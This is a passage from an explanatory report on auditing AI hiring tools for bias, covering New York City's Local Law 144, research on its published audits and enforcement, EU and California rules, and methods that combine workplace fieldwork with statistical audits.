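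Fieldwork is usually a poor substitute for company records when the question is how large an effect is. The Swedish retailer could learn from its own files that managers were passing over people with non-European-sounding names. An ethnographer might have spent a year in two shops and seen too few interviews to be sure of this.

The files are much less useful for deciding what to do about it. If managers choose familiar names when everyone on a list seems equally qualified, the company could hide the names. If they distrust the tests and go back to people they already know, hiding names would do little, and the company would have to replace the tests or persuade managers that they are worth using. If managers used to hire through their current employees, many of whom had immigrant backgrounds, and the new procedure stopped them from doing so, the company may have to allow it again.

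The company could quickly test the first of these explanations with an experiment that hid names on a random half of its lists and recorded whom managers invited. Watching a few managers use the lists, or asking them about particular choices, would help the company decide whether that was the right experiment.

Researchers also have to know in advance what to record. Few people designing a hiring database would think to include whether anyone reviewed an AI-written rubric, or whether recruiters kept their own spreadsheets. Once a fieldworker or interviewer notices a practice like this, a company can log it and a researcher can vary it in an experiment.

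Interpreting even a large trial can require knowing what recruiters actually do. In the second micro1 experiment, 19,133 people skipped the AI interview, and recruiters were officially free to shortlist any of them. Aka and colleagues report that in practice recruiters didn't consider them. The interview therefore worked as a cutoff for three quarters of those invited, though the experiment's rules alone would suggest that it gave recruiters extra information about some applicants.

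## What has research on New York City's audit law found?

How recruiters use a tool can also determine whether an employer in New York City has to audit it. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. It was the first law of its kind, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Researchers have since searched for the audits, analysed the ones they found and interviewed people who work on them.

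### What the law requires

The law covers what it calls an "automated employment decision tool", a narrower category than hiring algorithms. The software must produce a simplified output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and a computer must have at least partly chosen the inputs and their weights. The law therefore doesn't cover a form that rejects anyone without a driving licence, or a formula whose weights a manager set by hand. It also covers only people who have applied for a specific job, which excludes LinkedIn searches for people to approach. Transcription software doesn't count, and the rubrics that recruiters write with ChatGPT probably don't either, because a rubric doesn't itself score candidates.

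The employer must also use the output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's final rule, that means doing one of the following:

- relying on the output alone;
- giving it more weight than any other criterion;
- using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must calculate the impact ratio (each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's) by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

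The employer then has to post the ratios on its website, along with the numbers used to calculate them, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

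Local Law 144 sets no passing mark for audits. The city's rule includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### One tool, two employers

Suppose a bank and an insurer buy the same software, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. The bank interviews the 50 highest scorers. It relies on the score alone, so it needs an audit. The insurer rejects applicants based on a total in which the software's score counts for 30%, a writing test for 35% and a recruiter's rating of the CV for 35%. The software's score doesn't outweigh the other criteria, so the insurer doesn't need an audit. Someone who applies to both companies will get a notice only from the bank.

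The insurer's percentages may be misleading, though. Suppose its busy recruiters rate nearly every CV between 70 and 75, and the writing tests all score between 70 and 80, while the software's scores range from 20 to 95. The CV rating can then change an applicant's total by at most 1.75 points and the writing test by 3.5, but the software can change it by 22.5. The software would largely determine the ranking despite having the smallest official weight. The rule doesn't specify whether "weight" means the official percentage or the actual effect on the ranking.

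The insurer's own records would show this. But many employers have no written formula, so someone would have to watch or question their recruiters. Recruiters who believe they have the final say would probably answer that the software only advises them.

### Searching 391 employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

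The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use this kind of software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses it, or may have posted an audit that the students didn't find. An outsider can confirm that an employer has complied, but can't tell whether one with no visible audit has failed to comply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When the researchers contacted employers to check their results, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

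One company said it used covered tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had become reluctant to use the tools, even without enforcement. The law may therefore have changed some employers' behaviour without leading to an audit, though it is unclear whether applicants fared better when employers avoided the tools.

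The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The audits that the researchers found had very favorable results. After removing duplicates, they had 13 reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with worse results keep them private. By their calculation, the maximum fine for one violation a day is $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could help someone win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. One employer had removed a report containing low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

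### What was in 116 audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team, which included American Civil Liberties Union staff, spent hundreds of hours collecting them, partly because the city's enforcement agency keeps no public collection. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs.

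In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study, nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were that low. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of individual ratios. A complete audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of them. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about 41% of audits will contain at least one. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because the groups can be tiny. For example, the 0.33 ratio for Asian women in the city's invented audit is based on 12 people.

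Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants recorded as Black pass, and the highest rate for any group is also 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If all of them were Black and none passed, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 200, or 25%, and the ratio would be 0.5.

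Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range further by reporting how many of the unidentified applicants passed, which the law doesn't require.

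Some audits had little connection with real applicants. The rule allows auditors to use test data if there isn't enough data from actual use, and 16% of reports did so. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit couldn't show whether the hiring tool discriminates.

Other reports contained real data, but not necessarily from the employer that published them. Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers' audits of HireVue tools seemed to share the same underlying results. This may be legal, because an auditor can pool data from several employers, but a job applicant can't tell how much of the data comes from the company she is applying to. Pooling can also hide disparities in particular jobs. Auditors also calculated impact ratios in different ways. The rule requires dividing by the highest rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but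 54% of audits had at least one that was.

An auditor of a scoring tool can follow the rule exactly and still miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores, along with measures that reflect how employers use the tools. To produce those measures, the auditor must find out each employer's cutoff.

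### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Some conducted the audits, and others prepared companies for them or advised on the results. Their accounts explain much about why so few audits appeared and why the published ones were so uneven.

Many auditors' first obstacle was clients asking whether they needed an audit at all. Several interviewees blamed the phrase "substantially assist", and those who knew how the law was drafted said vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow it. The researchers also read 46 public comments on the city's proposed rule. Civil society groups often wanted to drop the phrase because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, while industry commenters wanted to keep it.

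Even when a client accepted that the law applied, the auditor still had to get the data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, and confidentiality agreements could block access. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor. Another said that some clients were "frugal" with their data and gave full access only after the first results suggested a problem. A published table doesn't show this, even though the ratios may depend on which batch of data the auditor received.

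Groves and colleagues report that auditors often inferred race or gender from names, although the city prohibits it. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split between men and women because the national population is roughly half and half. Other clients thought they couldn't be biased because they didn't collect demographic data. One auditor said that little would stop a dishonest colleague, who could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

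The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some thought that giving a client advice compromised their independence, while others said that working closely with clients improved the data and therefore the audit. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent. The final rule appears to prohibit this, since an independent auditor can't be an employee of the company that uses the tool.

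The interviews also support the suspicion that employers hide bad results. Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, report that several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the auditors' experience, many of the tools on the market, if not most, fail the four-fifths rule. People who sell advice on reducing bias have some interest in saying that bias is common, and outsiders can't check the unpublished results. But the auditors had seen those results, and their accounts fit the surprisingly good ratios in the early reports.

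Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective system of auditing. The auditors they interviewed were somewhat less critical. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones possible, and another said that audits had got clients thinking about responsible AI. The researchers interviewed mainly auditors and did not sit in on the meetings where employers and their lawyers decided whether the law covered a tool. That decision may be the most important step.

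### Has the city enforced the law?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. For the first two years it relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report employers that haven't had the required audit, but applicants have no reason to complain if they don't know that an employer used an automated tool.

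In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline never reached DCWP. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DCWP found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases among the same companies.

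Some of the 17 potential violations might turn out to be legal once someone established how the companies used their tools. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Wright and colleagues had described the same problem the year before.

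DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of a firm that conducts these audits. In 2026 the department also got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. Law firms benefit when clients worry about enforcement, but the extra resources are real. These changes make the department better able to investigate, but employers still have discretion to decide that a tool isn't covered.

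### Is a narrow calculation worth having?

A standard calculation has several advantages. An auditor needs only applicants' results, sex and race, and doesn't have to inspect the code. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company built to do the calculations the New York law requires. Automation should make these calculations cheap. If auditors could choose their own measures, clients could shop around for the most flattering one. A regulator can also check whether a required table is on a website much more easily than it can judge a written discussion of fairness. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits only because the law made employers publish roughly the same kind of table.

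The tables are less comparable than they look. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues objected to comparing every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. If there are 14 groups, the highest rate is often partly due to luck, so the other groups look worse than they should. Statisticians normally choose the comparison before seeing the results.

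Most of these faults could be fixed while keeping the calculation narrow, without auditors having to understand everything that happens in a recruiter's office. The city could require separate results for each employer and job, replace the median score with the cutoffs employers actually use, and publish all the audits in one place. It could also add age and disability, which the audits now leave out.

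The rule on who must do an audit is harder to fix. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses the result. The insurer in the earlier example would then need an audit too. They acknowledge that this change would remove employers' incentive under the present rule to rely less on their software. But that incentive does little if employers can get the same exemption just by saying they rely on it less, so the broader definition seems better.

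### Europe and California

The EU's AI Act is closer to this approach. It treats software intended for screening or evaluating job applicants as high-risk, with some exceptions for tools that don't materially influence a decision. The exceptions don't apply to tools that profile people, so the insurer probably couldn't avoid the Act by giving its score a weight of 30%.

How people use the tool still matters for the Act's human oversight duties. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the software must allow them to understand its output and override it. A recruiter with two days to read 400 applications may be able to override the software but not have time to work out when to do so. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027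 at the latest.

California has two sets of rules. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes them as part of an increasingly complex landscape for employers. Since 1 October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have explicitly applied discrimination law to automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. These regulations cover more tools than New York City's test does, because a tool can help with a decision without being the most important factor.

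California's privacy regulations are narrower. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law will have new duties, including giving notice, when they use technology to replace or substantially replace human hiring decisions. Human involvement exempts a tool from these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The recruiter who moves her AI agent's choices to interview almost without looking probably wouldn't meet these conditions.

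## How can fieldwork and formal audits be combined?

In New York City and California, an employer's legal duties can depend on how its recruiters use a tool. A fieldworker can find out how recruiters use the tool, and an auditor can measure how applicants fare as a result, so the two together can find problems that either would miss alone.

### How a ratio of 0.90 becomes 0.52

Suppose the call-centre company also uses its games to choose people for a popular management programme, and 100 people from each of two groups apply. The vendor's manual recommends a cutoff of 70, so the auditor tests the tool at 70. Sixty applicants from group A and 54 from group B pass, so the impact ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

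Two fieldworkers then spend a month with the programme's recruiters and find that they actually use a cutoff of 85, because far more people apply than the programme can take. Recruiters at MultiCo similarly varied their cutoffs with demand. With a cutoff of 85, 20 people from group A and 12 from group B pass. The fieldworkers also see recruiters look through the applicants who scored just below the cutoff and let six of them through, five from group A and one from group B.

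| What the count covers | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 70, as in the manual | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Cutoff of 85, as in the office | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Cutoff of 85, plus the rescues | 25 | 13 | 0.52 | 2.2 |

The last column gives z, the result of the significance test, which usually has to reach 1.96 to count as significant. The gap at 85 falls short of that, despite the alarming ratio. With 200 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, z would be 2.2.

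The final gap only just passes the test, and nobody had planned to test it. The fieldworkers chose it because it looked striking, and anyone who watches recruiters for long enough will see some striking pattern that is due to chance. The company should therefore repeat the count in the next recruitment round, using only new applicants.

The evidence about the rescues is weaker still. Six coin tosses split five to one or more unevenly 22% of the time. The number of near misses in each group also matters. If 15 people from group A and three from group B scored between 80 and 84, the recruiters rescued a third of each, and the imbalance came from the scores. If there were ten from each group, they rescued half of one and a tenth of the other, which looks much more like favouritism. The tool's records can show how many near misses each group had, but not why the recruiters chose those six, who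 may all have been former interns.

### Fieldwork before the audit

When nobody knows how recruiters use a tool, it makes sense to start with fieldwork. The fieldworker watches for a few weeks and lists what might matter: the cutoffs in use, the documents recruiters feed into the software, the candidates who bypass it, and what happens when someone disagrees with a score. She and the auditor then choose the items for the audit that affect the most people or could do the most harm.

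The auditor turns each fieldwork finding into a test with a criterion fixed in advance. If recruiters use a cutoff score of 85 for popular programmes, he calculates the impact ratio at 85. If they substitute a LinkedIn profile when a CV is missing, he submits both documents for the same people and compares the scores.

The fieldworker needs permission to sit in the office. The auditor needs either an account to run the tool or a file of scores that records each applicant's group, but doesn't need the code. This design can establish whether the tool fails under conditions that occur in practice, but not how common those conditions are across the company or what recruiters do with the results.

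Even a simple map of the hiring process can help auditors choose what to test. *Introduction and background*, from the AI fairness project AEQUITAS, charts how a recruitment firm finds people through its own database, online platforms and direct outreach. A matching tool ranks the candidates in the database, recruiters interview and shortlist candidates, and the client gets the final selection. An auditor with this map would know to ask about people recruiters find outside the database, since the tool may never rank them.

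Somebody also has to decide whose problems to test for first. Kaya and Bogers point out that unfair recommendations can hurt companies and recruiters as well as job seekers, but they distinguish between these harms because a job seeker may face discrimination or lose a job. That seems a good reason to start with the tests that matter to applicants.

### Observing decisions while the system logs them

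A company that wants to know where a disparity arises can have a fieldworker watch recruiters make decisions while its software records them. Before the fieldwork starts, the company gives every application a random code. The software logs the score, the cutoff in force, the time a recruiter opened the file, and the decision. The fieldworker writes down the code, the time, and what the recruiter did and said. Afterwards, an analyst joins the two sets of records.

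Fieldwork can show an analyst what the log entries mean. Suppose the log labels many applicants "withdrew", and the fieldworker sees recruiters choose this label for people they never called back, because it is the only one that doesn't require a written reason. An analyst who had only the log would assume these people had dropped out and exclude them from the selection rate. If 30 of a group's 100 applicants pass and another 30 have the label, excluding those labeled "withdrew" raises the group's selection rate from 30% to 43%.

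The fieldworker may have watched only six rescues, but the log also contains the ones she didn't see. In each, a candidate below the cutoff moved forward. The analyst can search for that pattern and perhaps find 400 cases, enough for a proper test.

This design needs the most access. The employer has to have data on applicants' race and gender, and it has to share its logs or persuade the vendor to share them. Recruiters have to agree to let a researcher link her notes to their decisions. The team can then establish at which step a gap opens, how large it is and what recruiters were doing at the time. Proving that applicants' names or backgrounds caused the gap would still take an experiment.

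### Fieldwork after an odd result

Sometimes the audit comes first and produces a result that nobody can explain. Suppose 12 branches use the same games and cutoff, and women's impact ratio is about 0.95 in 11 of them and 0.60 in the other. The auditor first checks the arithmetic and whether one low result in 12 could be due to chance. If the result still looks odd, a fieldworker visits that branch and a similar one with an ordinary result, ideally without knowing which is which.

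The fieldworker might discover that one branch makes applicants play the games in its office at three in the afternoon, when many parents collect children from school, and fails anyone who leaves early. If this explains the gap between women's and men's results, women should do about as well as men in the branch's morning sessions. The auditor can check the records, and if women did worse in the mornings too, the fieldworker has to look for another explanation.

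The auditor needs results for each branch, and the fieldworker needs the cooperation of a manager whose branch has just had a bad result. Together they can establish a likely cause and test one of its consequences. The fieldwork may also start too late, since the branch could have changed its schedule after the audit, leaving only old records and people's memories. The 82 positions where Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants would have been good sites for this fieldwork, but the applications dated from 2018 to 2022.

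### Seven questions about a tool

*A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) offers a socio-technical matrix, a form that a fieldworker and an auditor could fill in together. Its seven rows are shown here with the paper's answers for Humantic AI, a product that predicts candidates' personalities.

| Row | What the assessor asks | Where to find the answer | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
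| Hiring system | What is it called? | Sales material | Humantic AI |
| Funnel stage | At which stage of hiring does it work? | Sales material | Screening |
| Goal | What is it for? | Sales material, interviews | Assessing personality |
| Data | What data train, test and run it? | Interviews, the data themselves | CVs, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles |
| Function | How does it work, and what does it optimise? | Interviews, the model itself | Matches personality profiles to jobs |
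| Assumption | Why should these data help an employer? | Interviews | Personality is a good predictor of fit with a job |
| Epistemological roots | Where does the assumption come from, and who disputes it? | Archives, interviews, ethnography | The theory that personality is stable and predicts performance |

The name identifies the product, and the stage matters because hiring tools feed into each other. If a sourcing tool has contacted mostly men, a CV screener that treats everyone alike will still forward mostly men, and an audit of the screener alone may show no problem.

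The goal should be specific, such as finding the top 1% of applicants while keeping the pool diverse. The data row covers everything the system uses, including information the applicant didn't supply. For the function, the assessor writes a plain description, such as "compares applicants' CVs with those of successful employees", and then inspects the model if the vendor allows it. Many audits already cover these three rows.

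Ordinary audits usually leave out a tool's assumption and its "epistemological roots." The assumption is the reason the vendor or employer thinks the tool works, and the roots are the older ideas that make this reason seem plausible. For example, a tool that scores applicants' voices assumes that voice reveals something about performance, and its roots include discredited attempts to read character from the body. Sloane and colleagues argue that testing whether such a tool "works as intended" misses the point if the intention rests on a false theory.

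They trace pymetrics' games to eugenics, through the idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it. But an employer can believe that a game measures attention without believing that people are born attentive. The history is a reason to be suspicious of today's games, but it can't show whether they predict anything about a job, so it is most useful when it leads someone to test them.

The matrix would also be better with a separate row for how each employer uses the tool. The paper includes this question in the assumption row and calls for ethnographers to study it, because some managers treat a tool's output as a suggestion and others simply follow it. In the invented case, the new row would contain the cutoff of 85 and the rescues. Sloane and colleagues filled in their examples for four products from public information and historical research, and they described the matrix as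 a proposal that still needed to be tried in practice.

### One person, two personalities

The last row for Humantic AI suggests a test. If personality is stable, a candidate's score shouldn't depend on whether she sends a PDF or a Word file. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested this for Humantic AI and a similar product, Crystal, in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. The team included Sloane, computer scientists, an industrial psychologist and an investigative journalist.

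Their method has eight steps:

1. Describe how employers use the system, and what goes in and comes out.
2. Identify what the vendor assumes will stay the same.
3. Choose what to vary, such as the file format.
4. Collect realistic data.
5. Make pairs of inputs that differ in only that respect, as far as possible.
6. Choose a measure of stability and a pass mark.
7. Run both versions through the system.
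8. Calculate how much the scores differ.

The data came from 94 graduate students at New York University, who supplied 89 CVs, 92 LinkedIn addresses and 32 Twitter names. The team took its main pass mark from a standard text on psychological testing. For decisions about individuals, two sets of scores should have a correlation of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95. Each product scores several traits, so these results are ranges:

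| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 or higher |
| CV or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| LinkedIn address added to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Same CV, a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 or higher |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal gave two people a "Steadiness" score of about 30 for a plain-text CV and about 60 for a PDF. For two others, the PDF score was about half the plain-text score. The differences between Crystal's scores for CVs and LinkedIn profiles are also hard to excuse, because the team submitted both on the same day. Changes in LinkedIn scores over several months are weaker evidence against the tool, since students update their profiles, but a measure of stable personality shouldn't change much when someone adds an internship.

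Humantic AI's figures for CVs and LinkedIn profiles probably make the software look better than it is. Early on, the team noticed that a CV containing a LinkedIn address often got exactly the same result as the LinkedIn profile, so they submitted documents containing only an email address they had used before. The software returned the earlier personality profile because it had permanently linked the address to a LinkedIn account. In one case, it linked a participant's account to the email address of someone listed as a reference.

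The team removed identifying details from the CVs in its later tests of Humantic AI. Among the 27 people whose original CVs didn't mention LinkedIn, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30, so the two sources hardly agreed. Exploring the product before measuring it helped here, as it would in an office. An auditor who had planned every test in advance and ignored the oddity might have reported that the product was fairly consistent.

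Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid way to assess personality. This holds for the versions they tested in 2020 and 2021, since a tool can't measure personality accurately if irrelevant details change its scores. But passing the stability test would have been little evidence of validity, because a tool that gave everyone a score of 50 would also pass.

The audit questioned the vendors' assumptions but included no fieldwork with employers. The team didn't know what cutoffs employers used or how they defined an ideal candidate, so it couldn't say whether the products led to discrimination. In the team's own examples, one HR department might interview everyone with a match score above 90%, while another might rank people by Steadiness and discard all but the top 25. At the second, a candidate could miss out on an interview by choosing the wrong file format. Rhea and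 colleagues recommend assessing adverse impact separately for each employer.

### FINDHR's auditing framework

FINDHR, the EU project that worked with job seekers in seven countries, has published a method for auditors as well as its advice for applicants. *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*, an entry in the EU's CORDIS research database, describes an Impact Assessment and Auditing Framework for product managers and auditors. The framework covers pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, which in work on fair algorithms usually refer to the data before a model learns from them, the learning itself, and adjustments to the results.

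A guide for software developers covers design, and an Equality Monitoring Protocol covers checks on a system after an employer starts using it. Combining them is sensible because a one-off audit wouldn't detect recruiters raising the cutoff the following month. FINDHR's *Just Hiring! How to counter discrimination in AI-powered software for recruitment*, a toolkit for developers, also includes mapping the people affected and testing in real-world settings instead of relying only on tests of separate modules.

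FINDHR's technical work started from the interviews with job seekers, according to the University of Amsterdam, a partner in the project. These interviews are a good source of ideas about whom a tool might harm, such as people who belong to more than one minority. But applicants don't see the cutoff or the rescues, so an auditor who uses the framework would still need to spend time with recruiters.

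### Did fieldwork change the BIAS project's software?

The BIAS project, which ran from late 2022 to October 2026, came closer to putting fieldworkers and developers on the same team. It surveyed Europeans about what employers had told them about AI. Its researchers also did interviews and longer observation in Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Türkiye, while its computer scientists built software to detect and reduce bias.

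*Using AI to promote equity in the job market* (Søraa, 2025) reported more than 200 interviews and ten long site visits. In Italy, the fieldwork lasted three months and included 26 interviews, two focus groups and 64 hours of observation. The two sites were a headhunting company that used AI to rank and summarise CVs, and the HR department of a charity or similar organisation that used AI to write candidate evaluations. The staff knew AI could be biased and supervised it as closely as they could. They also trusted their gut feeling, though they recognised it could lead them to favour people like themselves.

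In two Italian cases, the software made recruiters notice their own bias. After the AI ranked a graduate of an online university first, one recruiter realised that he looked down on such universities. Another compared the instructions she had given the AI with her colleagues' and saw that she preferred a certain style of management. An impact ratio by race or gender would show neither bias. An auditor could now test for the first by submitting CVs that differ only in whether the university is online. The recruiters' accounts don't show that they judged candidates differently afterwards.

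Other fieldworkers followed Chinese job seekers in Norway and the Netherlands. The job seekers struggled mainly with language and work visas, and they could only speculate about whether an employer used AI. Some of these problems would remain even if the software were perfectly fair.

Søraa labelled these results preliminary. According to CORDIS's *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market*, the project planned to deliver the full ethnographic report in about April 2026, a year after the fieldwork was due to end. Leiden University's *Experts call for fairer AI recruitment during BIAS Project panel at CPDP* (2026) reports that speakers on a conference panel that year, which included project members, attributed bias in AI recruitment partly to organisations' cultures and their assumptions about what makes a candidate suitable.

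The detection software tests language models, not hiring decisions. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024) describes one of its methods, which uses word embeddings. These represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses are close together. Suppose "man" has a closeness of 0.5 to "executive" and 0.3 to "parents", while "woman" has 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are +0.2 for "man" and −0.2 for "woman", so the model associates men with careers more than it does women, by 0.4. The real test uses lists of words, divides the result by the spread of the differences, and reshuffles the words to check whether random lists would produce as large a gap.

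Another method gives a model a sentence with a blank, such as "___ is a programmer", and compares how likely the model is to fill in "he" or "she", adjusting for how likely it is to use each pronoun in general. The project has worked on German, Dutch, Icelandic, Norwegian, Turkish and Italian. Stereotypes differ between countries, so a translated English word list could miss some of them.

Social research most clearly affected the software here. Puttick and colleagues drew on interviews, surveys, studies of local stereotypes and workshops with HR staff, charities and AI specialists. According to CORDIS, the workshops supplied knowledge about human bias for the detection methods. Leiden University (2025) describes the project's empirical and desk research as the foundation for the design of its bias-reduction tool, the Debiaser.

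The research may have changed the developers' approach too. Puttick, Rigotti and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of starting with a diversity measure and adjusting an existing ranking system until it scores better. They prefer to consider people's values from the start of the design. By June 2026, the project had a proof-of-concept recruiting agent to demonstrate, according to Crowdhelix's *Tackling Bias in AI Recruitment* (2026).

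The workshops and interviews influenced the software, but none of these accounts names a feature that developers changed because of something a fieldworker saw during the long office observations. The timing made this difficult, since the detection framework came out in July 2024 and the fieldwork was due to continue until about April 2025. Researchers who wanted to show such influence could list each observation, the change it prompted and the test results before and after.

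### Cost and confidentiality

Fieldwork can take months, as it did at MultiCo, and few employers would pay for that every year. Rhea and colleagues spent only about $3,000 on subscriptions, but their tests ran for almost ten months. An auditor could make a shorter visit, because they don't need to understand the whole company. The observation in Italy took 64 hours, which is less than two working weeks. In that time, an auditor could probably learn which cutoff an office uses and who can override it, though the visit wouldn't be long enough to catch rare events. Large employers could afford such a visit, and small ones that use the same product in the same way could perhaps share one.

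Auditing companies already do some fieldwork. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* describes how the company inspects documents, interviews employees and observes selected procedures. The interviews and observations cover how its clients test for bias and manage risk. Spending a few days with the recruiters would be a modest addition to these audits.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the most informative design links a recruiter's remarks to an applicant's race and score. Replacing names with random codes helps, but if a programme has only two recruiters, their manager can guess who said what. The fieldworker should keep the key to the codes away from the employer and report remarks only in a form that doesn't identify anyone.

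Employers may also lack the demographic data, since European law restricts the collection of sensitive information such as ethnicity or disability. WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) reports that one of FINDHR's proposed solutions is secure multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.

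A simple version works for adding numbers. Suppose three employers want to know how many disabled applicants they rejected in total, and the true figures are 12, 20 and 8. The first adds a secret random number, 500, to its 12 and passes on 512. The second adds its 20 and passes on 532. The third adds its 8 and returns 540 to the first, which subtracts the 500 and announces a total of 40. No employer has revealed its own figure, though the first and third could work out the second's if they shared what they knew. More elaborate versions could combine one organisation's records of ethnicity with another's records of who passed.

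WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Asia Biega found FINDHR's protocol clear on paper but difficult enough to implement that people might prefer other solutions. The protocol also wouldn't protect the recruiters, because their remarks are in a notebook, not a database.

### Independence and standard results

An observer needs the company's goodwill, which may make her reluctant to criticise it. Sloane and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which internal auditors have better access and external ones have more credibility. Rhea and colleagues faced this choice a week into their tests, when Humantic AI noticed them and offered to collaborate. They declined, which protected their independence but meant giving up a possible look at the model and its data.

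A fieldworker who wants to watch recruiters can't decline in the same way. But the company could give the fieldworker and the auditor separate contracts that don't let it veto their findings, and the auditor could decide which calculations to run before reading the fieldworker's notes. It would be better still if a regulator could demand access, because the fieldworker would no longer depend on an invitation.

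Another objection is that field notes don't produce results comparable across companies, but numerical audits aren't fully standard either. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025) includes a caveat about the "current absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that this absence leads to audits of uneven quality and may leave auditors liable for false assurance.

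Still, two auditors with the same data and the same formula should get the same ratio, while two fieldworkers may describe the same office quite differently. The solution is probably to keep the standard calculation and ask fieldworkers for a few facts that others can check:

- the cutoff for each job, and who set it;
- how many candidates below it went through, and how many above it didn't;
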